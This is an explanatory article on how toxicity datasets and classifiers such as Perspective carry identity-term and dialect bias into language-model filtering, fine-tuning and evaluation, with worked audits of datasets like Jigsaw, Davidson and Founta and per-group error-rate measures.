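# Toxicity data and identity bias in language models: dataset audits, corpus filtering, fine-tuning and moderation

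## How toxicity data enters a language model

A toxicity dataset is a collection of short texts, mostly comments from online forums, that people have labeled as abusive or harmless. Researchers built the early ones to train toxicity classifiers, which score a text by how rude, abusive or hateful readers would probably find it. Publishers wanted these scores because their comment sections received more comments than human moderators could review. Developers of language models later adopted both the datasets and the classifiers, and now use them to filter training text, adjust trained models and test what the models write. Mistakes in the data can therefore affect language models as well as comment moderation. The best-documented mistake concerns the names of social groups.

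### The fault that started the research

In 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective, a free online service that scores comments for toxicity. That September, Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported that Perspective gave high scores to some self-descriptions that insulted nobody. "I am a gay black woman" scored 87 percent and "I am a black trans woman with HIV" scored 77 percent, while "I am a man" was among the phrases rated least toxic. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, tried a series of self-descriptions that included disabilities, and "I am a woman who is deaf" scored highest.

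Roberts (2017) reported in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* that, according to a person familiar with Jigsaw, comments containing such phrases very often also contained swear words or other offensive language. Jigsaw's own researchers, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), gave the same explanation in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They found that "gay" was far more common in the toxic comments of their training data than in the data as a whole (3% against 0.5%), and that their models had over-generalised from this to sentences like "I am a gay man".

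A model can learn the wrong lesson from a correctly labelled dataset if people use a word mostly in attacks and seldom in ordinary talk. A test set with the same imbalance will not expose the problem. Careless labelling was therefore not the only cause here. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching case on the episode, reports that the model had done well on its test data and that Jigsaw had also audited the raters' labels for accuracy.

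The fault persisted after the first version of Perspective. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four corpus filters and three guardrails (models that screen the prompts and outputs of a language model in use) on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Llama-Guard, Meta's guardrail, the figures were 38.1% and 21.5%. A list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Some of the flags may have been justified, but two annotators who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure calls for some caution because both annotators were students, the sample deliberately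 favoured cases where the systems disagreed, and the figure covers all flagged content, whatever group it mentions.

### The basic terms

*Toxicity* is rude, abusive or hateful language, as judged by annotators or by a classifier trained on their labels. "Only an idiot would write this" is toxic. Under Jigsaw's definition, which many researchers adopted, a comment is toxic if it is impolite or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review prompted by the API's closure at the end of 2026, point out that raters were instructed to label a comment toxic if it met either half of the definition, so the labels do not match the published wording.

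*Hate speech* is narrower than toxicity and means abuse aimed at people because of a group they belong to. "Deaf people are too stupid to vote" is hate speech, whereas the remark about the idiot is only toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found studies that set out to measure hate speech but used the general toxicity score without mentioning the difference.

An *identity term* is a word that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf". Dixon and colleagues use the expression for ordinary group names, while Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, apply it to slurs. The ordinary names cause the difficulty because people use the same word to attack a group and to describe themselves.

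A *false positive* is a harmless text that a classifier flags as toxic, such as "I am gay". A *false negative* is a toxic text that it fails to flag, such as "Her kind should stay out of our schools", which contains no swear words or slurs.

*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, such as several billion web pages. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand customer-service conversations used to turn the model into a help-desk assistant.

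### Four points of entry

Toxicity data serves first as labels for training a classifier. In the pipeline Garg and colleagues describe, someone samples comments, often by keyword search, because abuse makes up no more than about 3% of tweets and a random sample would contain little of it. Raters then label the comments under written guidelines, and a model learns to predict the labels. For Perspective, 5,000 crowd-workers rated comments from Wikipedia, with ten workers rating each comment. The labels depend a good deal on who the raters are. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" was called toxic by 80% of a control pool of raters and by none of a pool of LGBTQ raters.

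Developers can use a toxicity classifier to filter a pretraining corpus. Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), is a well-documented case. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained two small classifiers on Jigsaw's labelled comments, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. They ran both over sentences from Common Crawl and deleted every sentence that scored above a set threshold. In a footnote, they warn that existing methods discriminate against minority groups. For the multilingual model *Apertus* (2025), developers instead removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores, which discarded the same share of every language however much abuse it contained.

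Developers also fine-tune models directly on toxic text. HateBERT, one of the filters in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, is a version of the language model BERT that was trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abusive content, to make it better at detecting abuse. Other developers fine-tune models on text that a classifier has scored as harmless, to make their output milder. In that case the model isn't trained on the toxicity dataset itself, but the dataset still determines, through the classifier, which examples the model receives.

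Finally, toxicity data is used to evaluate finished models. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark, consists of 100,000 prompts, each the opening of an English web sentence. The model continues each prompt 25 times, and the tester scores the continuations with Perspective. Results include the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. When researchers rescored the same prompts with a later version of Perspective, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

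The same data often enters at more than one of these points. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to constructing pretraining corpora, used 320,000 examples from Jigsaw's datasets to build its classifier, then tested how well the classifier's scores correlated with Perspective's on 50,000 web documents. A high correlation would show that the classifier reproduces Perspective's scoring closely, but it would not reveal errors they share.

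### One labelling error at four stages

Ten raters might read the invented comment "My brother is gay and I worry when he walks home alone." If six mark it toxic, reacting to the unhappy subject or to a word they mostly see in insults, the dataset records it as toxic. One wrong label among a hundred thousand would make no measurable difference. But if raters label similar comments the same way, and the dataset has few friendly uses of "gay" to offset them, the classifier learns to raise its toxicity score whenever the word occurs.

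A developer runs this classifier over a web crawl. A support forum for families contains nearly the same sentence. The classifier scores it 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5, so the filter deletes it. The language model then trains on a corpus where harmless uses of "gay" are rarer than on the web, but politely worded hostile remarks remain.

After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model on texts with low toxicity scores to make its output milder. The brother's sentence has a high score, so it is again missing, this time from the examples of good writing. If the developer had instead fine-tuned a detector on high-scoring text, the sentence would have appeared as an example of abuse.

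In the final test, the model is prompted about family life and still produces a sentence much like the original. The classifier scores it at 0.6, which adds one more toxic output to the test report. A stricter filter, the obvious remedy, deletes more sentences about brothers.

Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop of this kind in real systems, though they say their account rests on qualitative evidence and a literature search. Individual steps have firmer support. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that detoxified models got worse at handling identity terms and African American English (AAE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and traced the failures to accidental correlations in toxicity datasets. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used Perspective both to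 filter a corpus and to grade the models they trained on it. Among outputs from their most strictly filtered model that Perspective scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human raters found that after strong detoxification most of the high-scoring outputs were not toxic at all. Neither study followed a particular error from the original rating to the final test, so the full loop is inferred from evidence for its separate steps.

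### The level of toxicity and the gap between groups

Toxicity and fairness need different measurements, because a model can write less abuse without becoming fairer. The *level* of toxicity is an average over a model's outputs, while the *gap* is the difference in such an average between groups. A model that is almost always polite has a low level, but it still has a serious gap if its rare insults all fall on Muslims. If a model insulted everyone equally, it would have no gap despite its high level.

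Welbl and colleagues prompted their models with tweets in African American English (AAE) and in what they call White Aligned English, before and after strictly filtering the training data.

| Measure (Welbl and colleagues) | Model | AAE prompts | White Aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective: probability of at least one toxic output in 25 | Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| | Strictly filtered | 0.22 | 0.14 |
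| Human raters: average toxicity | Unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| | Strictly filtered | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective's toxicity scores fell steeply for both dialects. The difference between the dialects shrank from 0.13 to 0.08, but the ratio grew from about 1.2 to about 1.6. Human raters saw little difference between the dialects in either model, which suggests that at least part of the gap came from Perspective itself. However, they rated only 100 samples for each combination, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they could have missed a small real gap.

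Removing toxic text from the training data can also reduce measured bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) trained small models on a small corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing all of these sentences significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance just as much but did not reduce bias to the same extent, so the smaller corpus did not cause the drop in bias. This result is consistent with the finding on dialects, because a filter can remove both hostile text about a group and harmless text by or about that group, and a stereotype benchmark will mainly reflect the loss of the hostile text.

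### Unequal errors and unequal portrayal

The gap differs between classifiers and models that generate text. In a classifier, it is a difference in error rates between groups. If a classifier flags 20 of every 100 harmless comments that mention Muslims, and 5 of every 100 that mention Christians, then people who write about Muslims lose more of their legitimate comments. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of queer slang, reports that Dolma's classifier flagged 7.81% of the dataset's examples and a version of HateBERT flagged 31.16%, although annotators had classed every example as harmless. These false positive rates are worrying, but establishing a gap would require a comparison with the rates for similar slang from other groups.

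The harm from unequal errors depends on how the operator uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives high scores to any comment containing the word "gay". If a website deletes high-scoring comments, it becomes hard to discuss gay life there. If moderators review the highest-scoring comments first, those comments may appear sooner, which disadvantages other commenters. If the site publishes all comments in one batch after review, the bias may not harm any commenters. Dixon and colleagues therefore distinguish "unintended bias", a property of the model, from "unfairness", an effect of its use.

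Generated text is unfair when it portrays groups unequally. Suppose a model writes ten stories about a Muslim shopkeeper and puts a crime in four of them, then writes ten about a Christian shopkeeper and puts a crime in one. No single story is an error, since there is no correct answer to compare it with, and the stories may not contain any rude words. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) calls negative or stereotyped depiction based on identity *representational harm*. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) also counts erasure, the omission of a group's language and experiences, as representational harm. An overly strict corpus filter can cause erasure even when the output contains no insults.

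A language model may also work less well for some people, for example by misreading questions in AAE. Papers classify this problem differently. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* gives it its own category, "capability fairness", and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) separates "quality of service" from representation, but the 2023 survey counts unequal performance as a representational harm. Two papers that both report "bias" may therefore have measured different things.

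Classifier errors can be mistaken for bias in the text a model generates. For open-ended prompts, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* favors detecting bias by comparing classifier scores, such as toxicity scores, rather than the probabilities of particular words. This works only to the extent that the classifier treats groups equally. If it raises the toxicity score whenever "lesbian" occurs, a biography containing the word will score as more toxic than an equally kind one without it, and the tester will conclude that the model portrays lesbians worse. Somebody has to read a sample of the outputs for each group to find out whether the fault lies in the writing or the scoring.

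## Checking a toxicity dataset for identity bias

An auditor can find much of the bias in a toxicity dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released a large test set of online comments in which crowd-workers had marked references to identity groups. They write that when classifiers link words such as "gay" and "muslim" with toxicity, the cause may be the mix of people who use a site, the prejudices of the people who label its comments, or how the comments were selected for labelling. Because comments are selected before they are labelled, careful labelling cannot correct a poor selection.

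### How the texts entered the dataset

Because abuse is rare, dataset makers search for it. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six widely cited datasets and found that none was a purely random sample. For three of them, the makers started with a random sample and added text that was likely to be abusive. The Wikipedia dataset, for instance, includes added comments by users blocked for personal attacks. For the other three, the makers chose topics or search words that tend to attract abuse, and these choices determined what most of the abuse would be about.

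The tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, then the most frequently used dataset in the field, came from a search of this second kind. Many of the tweets discuss whether women are fit to be football commentators, a subject that drew a lot of sexist remarks. As a result, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" are among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were.

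A few prolific authors can have the same effect. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in this dataset, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier trained on these tweets may learn one person's usual subjects and phrasing, which will do little to help it recognise racism from anyone else.

Topic searches link identity terms to abuse, just as they did with "football". In a dataset by Warner and Hirschberg, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" occur in abusive posts, although only 14.3% of all posts are abusive. In a set of Facebook posts by Kumar and co-authors, even common Arabic names such as Nahid correlate strongly with abuse.

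The topic-sampled datasets also contain more abuse without abusive words. Wiegand and colleagues found a word from their lexicon of abuse in 33% to 51% of the abusive posts in these sets, compared with 65% to 77% in the boosted random sets. A sentence accusing Muslims of marrying children contains no slur, so a simple classifier can learn little from it except the name of the group. In *Implicitly abusive language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) later argued that the design of existing datasets makes this kind of abuse hard to learn.

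Listing the words most closely tied to the abusive label and counting posts per author are quick checks that would have exposed most of these problems. A third check is to test a classifier on a dataset built by other researchers. The 2019 study did this using the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's flags that are right with the share of the abuse it finds. A classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored 80.5 on tweets from the same dataset and between 53 and 62 on the five others. Classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments and on the Founta dataset, about 100,000 tweets from a boosted random sample, scored about 85 on each other's data.

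The Founta word list looks better because abusive words rank highest, but two of the ten are forms of the n-word ending in "-a", which many African Americans use among themselves without hostility. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes a related problem with the search terms behind another dataset, which Davidson had published with other co-authors in 2017. Those terms came from Hatebase, a crowdsourced lexicon of hate speech. Some of the terms common among speakers of AAE appeared on Twitter far more often than the rest, so the search collected a disproportionate number of AAE tweets.

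Topic sampling may nevertheless deserve less blame than it gets, because Wiegand and colleagues compared datasets that differed in source as well as in sampling method. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) separated the two by drawing samples of 20,000 comments from one source at a time, either at random or with topic words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". On Wikipedia comments, the F1 score for the abusive class was 65.6 with random samples and 52.0 with topic samples. On comments from the Civil Comments platform, it was 33.7 and 28.9. Changing the source therefore made more difference than changing the sampling method. However, the comments in both pools had already been selected in some way, and the experiment measured accuracy, not bias against any group. The result is still a reason to inspect a dataset's source as well as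 its search terms.

### How the labels fall on identity terms

After establishing where the texts came from, the auditor counts identity terms. Dixon and colleagues compared how often each of 51 common identity terms occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. For "gay", the figures were 3% and 0.5%, as mentioned earlier. The auditor most needs to know how often a comment containing the term is labelled toxic, and can calculate this with Bayes' rule from those two figures and the overall share of toxic comments. That share was 9.6% in the test set that Dixon and colleagues held out from the same data.

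P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) ÷ P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58

Raters had labelled about 58% of the comments containing "gay" as toxic, six times the overall rate. In a training set of 127,820 comments, that is roughly 370 toxic comments with the word and 270 non-toxic ones. The 58% is approximate because it relies on a rounded published figure, that 3% of toxic comments contain "gay". Rounding alone means the rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 68%. For other terms, the same calculation gives more varied rates than this well-known example suggests.

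| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
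| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The toxicity rates for "black" and "white" are close to the base rate of 9.6%, and the rate for "bisexual" is well below it. Some of these rates are based on very few comments. "Transgender" occurs in about 26, of which perhaps five are toxic, and "bisexual" in about 38, of which one is. An auditor should print the counts next to the percentages, because a rate based on 38 comments is unreliable. The lack of examples is also a defect in the dataset, because the classifier will have learned almost nothing about how people use the word.

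Google's teaching case makes a stronger claim, that most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic. In Dixon and colleagues' published list, "gay" is the only term for which this is true. The two accounts may describe different versions of the training data. A classifier can still learn to use a term as a sign of toxicity when fewer than half of the comments containing it are labeled toxic, if that rate is well above the average. The ratio of the term's rate to the base rate is therefore more useful than a 50% cutoff. This ratio is 6 for "gay" here and 5.6 for "Jew" in the Warner and Hirschberg data. Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by its logarithm, called pointwise mutual information.

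The count should also account for comment length. Toxic comments on Wikipedia tend to be short, and so are plain statements such as "I am gay", so these statements are likely to resemble abuse in length as well as wording. When Dixon and colleagues later added harmless examples to rebalance the data, they found it especially important to balance each range of comment lengths separately.

### When a real correlation misleads

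One might object that the classifier has learned a real pattern. Some groups attract more abuse than others, and Google says the raters labelled the comments correctly. If 58% of comments containing "gay" are toxic, the word is evidence of toxicity, and a classifier that ignored it would discard information.

The 58% figure applies only to this dataset, however. The word "gay" occurs in 3% of toxic comments and about 0.23% of harmless ones, so it is roughly 13 times as frequent in toxic comments. If the word occurred at these same rates on another site where only 1% of comments were toxic, Bayes' rule gives a toxic share of about 11% for comments containing "gay". The share would be even lower on a forum for gay people, where harmless uses are far more common. Boosted sampling deliberately raises the proportion of toxic comments, so a correlation from a boosted dataset will usually overstate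 the risk on a live site.

The average toxicity of comments that mention an identity also should not decide how a particular comment is judged when its other words make the answer clear. A person who reads "I am a gay man" knows that it is harmless, and abuse in other comments is no reason to doubt that. Dixon and colleagues' models could use context, but with too few harmless examples, training did not penalise them for ignoring it. An identity term can be good evidence of toxicity in combination with other words, as in hate speech, but it is a mistake to give the term weight on its own.

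Identity terms correlate most strongly with toxicity labels for the groups that attract the most abuse. A classifier that relies on these correlations will therefore wrongly flag harmless comments most often when they are by or about the people moderation is supposed to protect. Better average accuracy does not by itself correct this imbalance.

### Who gave the labels

There is good evidence that many labels on tweets in dialect are wrong, whereas the objection assumes that the labels are right. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, estimated the dialect of tweets in the Davidson and Founta datasets with a model that had learned from geolocated tweets and census data which words go with which population. The probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson data and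 at 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta data. The correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker (−0.06 and 0.14), so the problem is mainly in the looser categories, which leave more to the annotators' judgment. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) applied the same dialect model to the Founta tweets and also found the AAE tweets skewed towards the negative classes.

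Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. On test tweets from the Davidson data, the classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. Its accuracy was still higher on AAE tweets (94.3% against 87.5%), because annotators had labelled so many of them offensive that a classifier could score well by flagging nearly all of them. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the system worked better for AAE speakers.

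To find out whether the annotators were part of the cause, Sap and colleagues had crowd-workers relabel 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a sign of the author's race. A third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet said 42.5% of AAE tweets could offend someone, compared with 33.1% for those shown the dialect and 30.1% for those given the race prompt. Only the race prompt significantly reduced the share of tweets that offended the workers themselves.

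The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so real differences in abusiveness between dialects cannot explain the drop. The experiment does not show which set of labels is correct. Three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same bias in five Twitter datasets. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each dataset, then ran it on tweets by users whose language, according to the census-based model, strongly matched that of Black or White Americans.

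| Training data | Predicted label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The researchers had expected more racist language in the White-aligned tweets. Only the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data predicted this, and its rates were very low (0.3% against 0.1%). The rates were probably low because most of the racist examples in that dataset attack Muslims and very few attack Black people.

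Differences in vocabulary could explain part of the gap. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only tweets that contained the same keyword, either the n-word ending in "-a" or a common sexist insult. Most of the gaps narrowed and a few reversed, but one widened. Among tweets with the sexist insult, the Founta classifier predicted hate speech for 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the White-aligned ones. This test is weaker evidence about labels than the relabelling experiment because nobody had checked which tweets were abusive, and the words the dialect model uses to recognise AAE may overlap with those annotators associate with abuse.

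Choosing annotators who were expected to know the subject did not remove the bias. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the Waseem data, but the resulting classifier still predicted sexism twice as often in Black-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones. Crowd-workers labelled the Founta data, and 48% of them were in Venezuela. The dataset's makers did not examine whether this affected the labels or whether the workers understood English well enough.

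Annotators' beliefs seem to affect their ratings more than their demographic categories do. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their views. Some of the posts were racist towards Black people, some were in AAE and some were merely vulgar. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). Black participants rated these posts as only slightly more offensive than White participants did, 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5. More conservative participants, however, rated the AAE posts as more toxic.

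In a second experiment, closer to ordinary dataset work, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. People who scored higher on racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts more mildly, though the link was weaker. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts agreed best with the ratings from people who scored high on these beliefs. A racially mixed pool of annotators therefore does not guarantee balanced labels, and averaging six ratings can hide sharp disagreement.

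*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) traces social stereotypes from annotators to classifiers. In the first study, 857 American adults rated eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals, for warmth and competence, then labelled 56 posts about those groups. For each additional point of competence (out of eight) they gave a group, participants assigned 3% more hate labels to posts about it, and their odds of disagreeing with other participants were about 25% lower. Warmth had no significant effect. Participants were apparently more likely to recognise an attack on a group they respected. The researchers chose posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the effect may be smaller on clear cases.

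Their second study used the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 trained research assistants had labelled. Nobody had recorded these annotators' own stereotypes, so Davani and colleagues measured how closely each group's name was associated with words for warmth and competence in English Wikipedia. Annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups associated with coldness or incompetence. In the third study, the researchers trained a classifier 100 times on random portions of the corpus. It made more false positives and false negatives on posts about those groups, and competence was about twice as strongly related to false positives as to false negatives. The classifier wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist".

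This chain from stereotype to error is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. The later studies measured stereotypes in language rather than in the annotators themselves, the classifier was weak (an average F1 score of 48), and some group names were rare in the corpus. An auditor can still use annotator disagreement as a simple warning sign. A classifier trained on the majority label is likely to make more mistakes on posts that mention a particular group if annotators disagree more about those posts than about posts that mention other groups.

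To check for this, the auditor needs each annotator's individual labels and some information about the annotators, and many datasets include neither. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus from Berkeley is an exception. According to *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), its annotators reported their race or ethnicity and rated every comment on ten separate scales, and the final score corrects for how harshly each annotator tends to rate. Such a correction can adjust for an annotator who is harsh about everything, but it would not by itself adjust for one who is harsh only about AAE.

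### What the annotators had to decide

Even a balanced group of annotators will produce skewed labels if the label definitions don't let them distinguish an insult from a familiar greeting. The workers who labelled the Davidson tweets could choose between hate speech, offensive language and neither, and were told to judge the whole tweet rather than single words. The offensive language category helped somewhat. Among tweets with the n-word ending in "-a", the resulting classifier predicted hate speech less often for Black-aligned tweets (58%) than for White-aligned ones (65%). Davidson and colleagues expect that many more of these tweets would have been classified as hate speech without that category. They suspect that the two labels in the Golbeck data, harassment and non-harassment, were too few.

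Other researchers have also criticised the middle category, arguing that a word AAE speakers use every day should never count as offensive. Davidson and colleagues agree that a classifier should not penalise African Americans for using such a word, but ask how it should treat a white user who directs the word at a Black user. No definition can settle this if annotators don't know who wrote the text.

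Annotation rules can greatly affect a dataset's labels, as they do in ToxicBias. In *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets*, Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya (2022) had two annotators mark the dataset's comments as socially biased or neutral, and an expert resolved disagreements. A comment that quotes another person's prejudiced statement counts as biased, because they regard repeating it as equally harmful. A comment that reports an insult to complain about it therefore gets the same label as the original insult. They also acknowledge that one of their comments, written in African American English (AAE) and containing the n-word, would be harmless from an African American and highly offensive from anyone else.

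ToxicBias has a sampling problem too. Sahoo and colleagues kept only comments with an "identity attack" score of at least 0.5. This filter removed nearly all ordinary mentions of the groups before annotation, and 80% of the 5,409 comments in the finished dataset are labelled biased. The dataset suits its purpose of sorting hostile comments by type and target, but it would be a poor basis for teaching a classifier to recognise harmless talk about Muslims. The paper also describes its source as Wikipedia comments, although the competition data it used came from Civil Comments, so an auditor should trace a dataset's origin independently.

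Missing context can also make a sentence impossible to label correctly. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) presents AUTALIC, a collection of Reddit sentences that nine annotators labelled for hostility to autistic people. One sentence is hard to classify alone, but the surrounding sentences show that it refers to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism. Annotators often disagreed with each other, and in a preliminary study they sometimes contradicted their own earlier labels. This difficulty is not visible in a dataset that gives each isolated sentence a single label.

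### Seven common datasets compared

The table lists the faults an auditor should expect in datasets that toxicity researchers often use or adapt.

| Dataset | Source | Labels | Known skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Wikipedia | Talk-page comments, with extra comments from blocked users | Toxic or not, with subtypes | "Gay" six times as frequent in toxic comments as in all comments |
| Civil Comments | About 1.8 million comments, 2015–2017 | Toxicity score and subtypes; identity references for some comments | About 8% toxic overall, 14% among comments mentioning "Trump"; selection method unclear |
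| Davidson | 24,783 tweets found with Hatebase terms | Hate speech, offensive, neither | 77% offensive; AAE over-represented and tied to "offensive"; no target groups |
| Founta | About 100,000 tweets, random sample plus likely abuse | Hateful, abusive, spam, normal | AAE tied to "abusive"; nearly half of workers in Venezuela |
| HateXplain | Posts from Twitter and Gab | Hate speech, offensive, normal; target group | Three groups make up 44.4% of labelled instances |
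| ToxiGen | Statements by a language model | Toxic or neutral | Made to weaken the link between group and label; synthetic wording |
| ToxicBias | 5,409 Civil Comments with high identity-attack scores | Biased or neutral; category, target and implied stereotype | 80% biased; 2,202 comments on race, 218 on politics |

The HateXplain figure comes from *PersonaHate* (2026), which also reports that the ten least frequent groups together account for 2.7% of its labelled instances. An overall score on such a dataset barely reflects performance on those ten groups. If a dataset lacks target-group labels, as the Davidson data does, an auditor cannot make this count and has to search for identity terms instead, which misses attacks that name no group.

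Developers increasingly generate the missing examples with language models. One such dataset, HateBenchSet, covers 34 subgroups and is better balanced by design. *PersonaHate* cautions that the dataset has only 7,838 samples, and that a classifier may learn the habits of the models that wrote them instead of how to recognise hate speech. Even when synthetic data has equal numbers per group, auditors still need to list the words most closely tied to each label, as they do for human-written text, because a stock phrase may give the label away.

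### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence concerns American English. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the main fairness benchmarks and found that most are similarly limited to English.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) brings together work on datasets in many languages. AfriHate contains hate speech and abuse data in fifteen African languages, labelled by native speakers who know the regional culture. In tests on AfriHate, classifier performance depended heavily on the language. The AfriHate paper also describes two opposite failures in the Global South, where platforms either do not moderate local languages at all or censor harmless posts because a keyword appears out of context. For Multilingual HateCheck, native-speaking experts wrote matched hateful and harmless examples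 in ten languages.

Such work is expensive, and many developers translate English data instead. Sabadin and colleagues note that recent multilingual guardrails, including one whose developers say it covers 119 languages, rely substantially on machine-translated English safety data. Translated data keeps the original topics and annotators' judgements, including any bias in them, and is unlikely to contain the insults or reclaimed words that local speakers use. It also leaves out posts that mix languages, such as Hindi and English, for which datasets remain scarce.

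For a language other than English, an auditor should first check whether native speakers wrote and labelled the texts, then count both the abusive and the harmless examples for each group. A shortage of abusive examples is easy to miss because a classifier that has hardly learned to recognise abuse in a language flags few texts of any kind, and so produces few false positives. Sabadin and colleagues tested five moderation systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handled worst could appear the most fairly treated when judged by false positives alone.

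## Measuring whether a toxicity classifier treats groups unequally

A skewed dataset makes bias in a classifier likely, but measuring that bias and identifying the groups it affects requires testing the trained classifier. Researchers often leave that test out. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate speech detection from 2017 to 2025. Of these, 20 (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, and some of the other 36 may have reported part of one. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report a full analysis.

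### Error rates for each group

The simplest measures count mistakes separately for each group:

FPR(g) = harmless texts about group g that the classifier flags ÷ all harmless texts about g

FNR(g) = toxic texts about group g that the classifier misses ÷ all toxic texts about g

FPR stands for false positive rate and FNR for false negative rate. The gap is the difference between a group's rate and the rate for other texts. Dixon and colleagues, whose measures Garg and colleagues list in their survey, added up these differences across identity terms to get one "equality difference" for each type of error:

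False positive equality difference = sum over all terms t of |FPR − FPR(t)|

The false negative version has the same form. An auditor needs both, because a classifier that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero for every group and so has no false positive gap.

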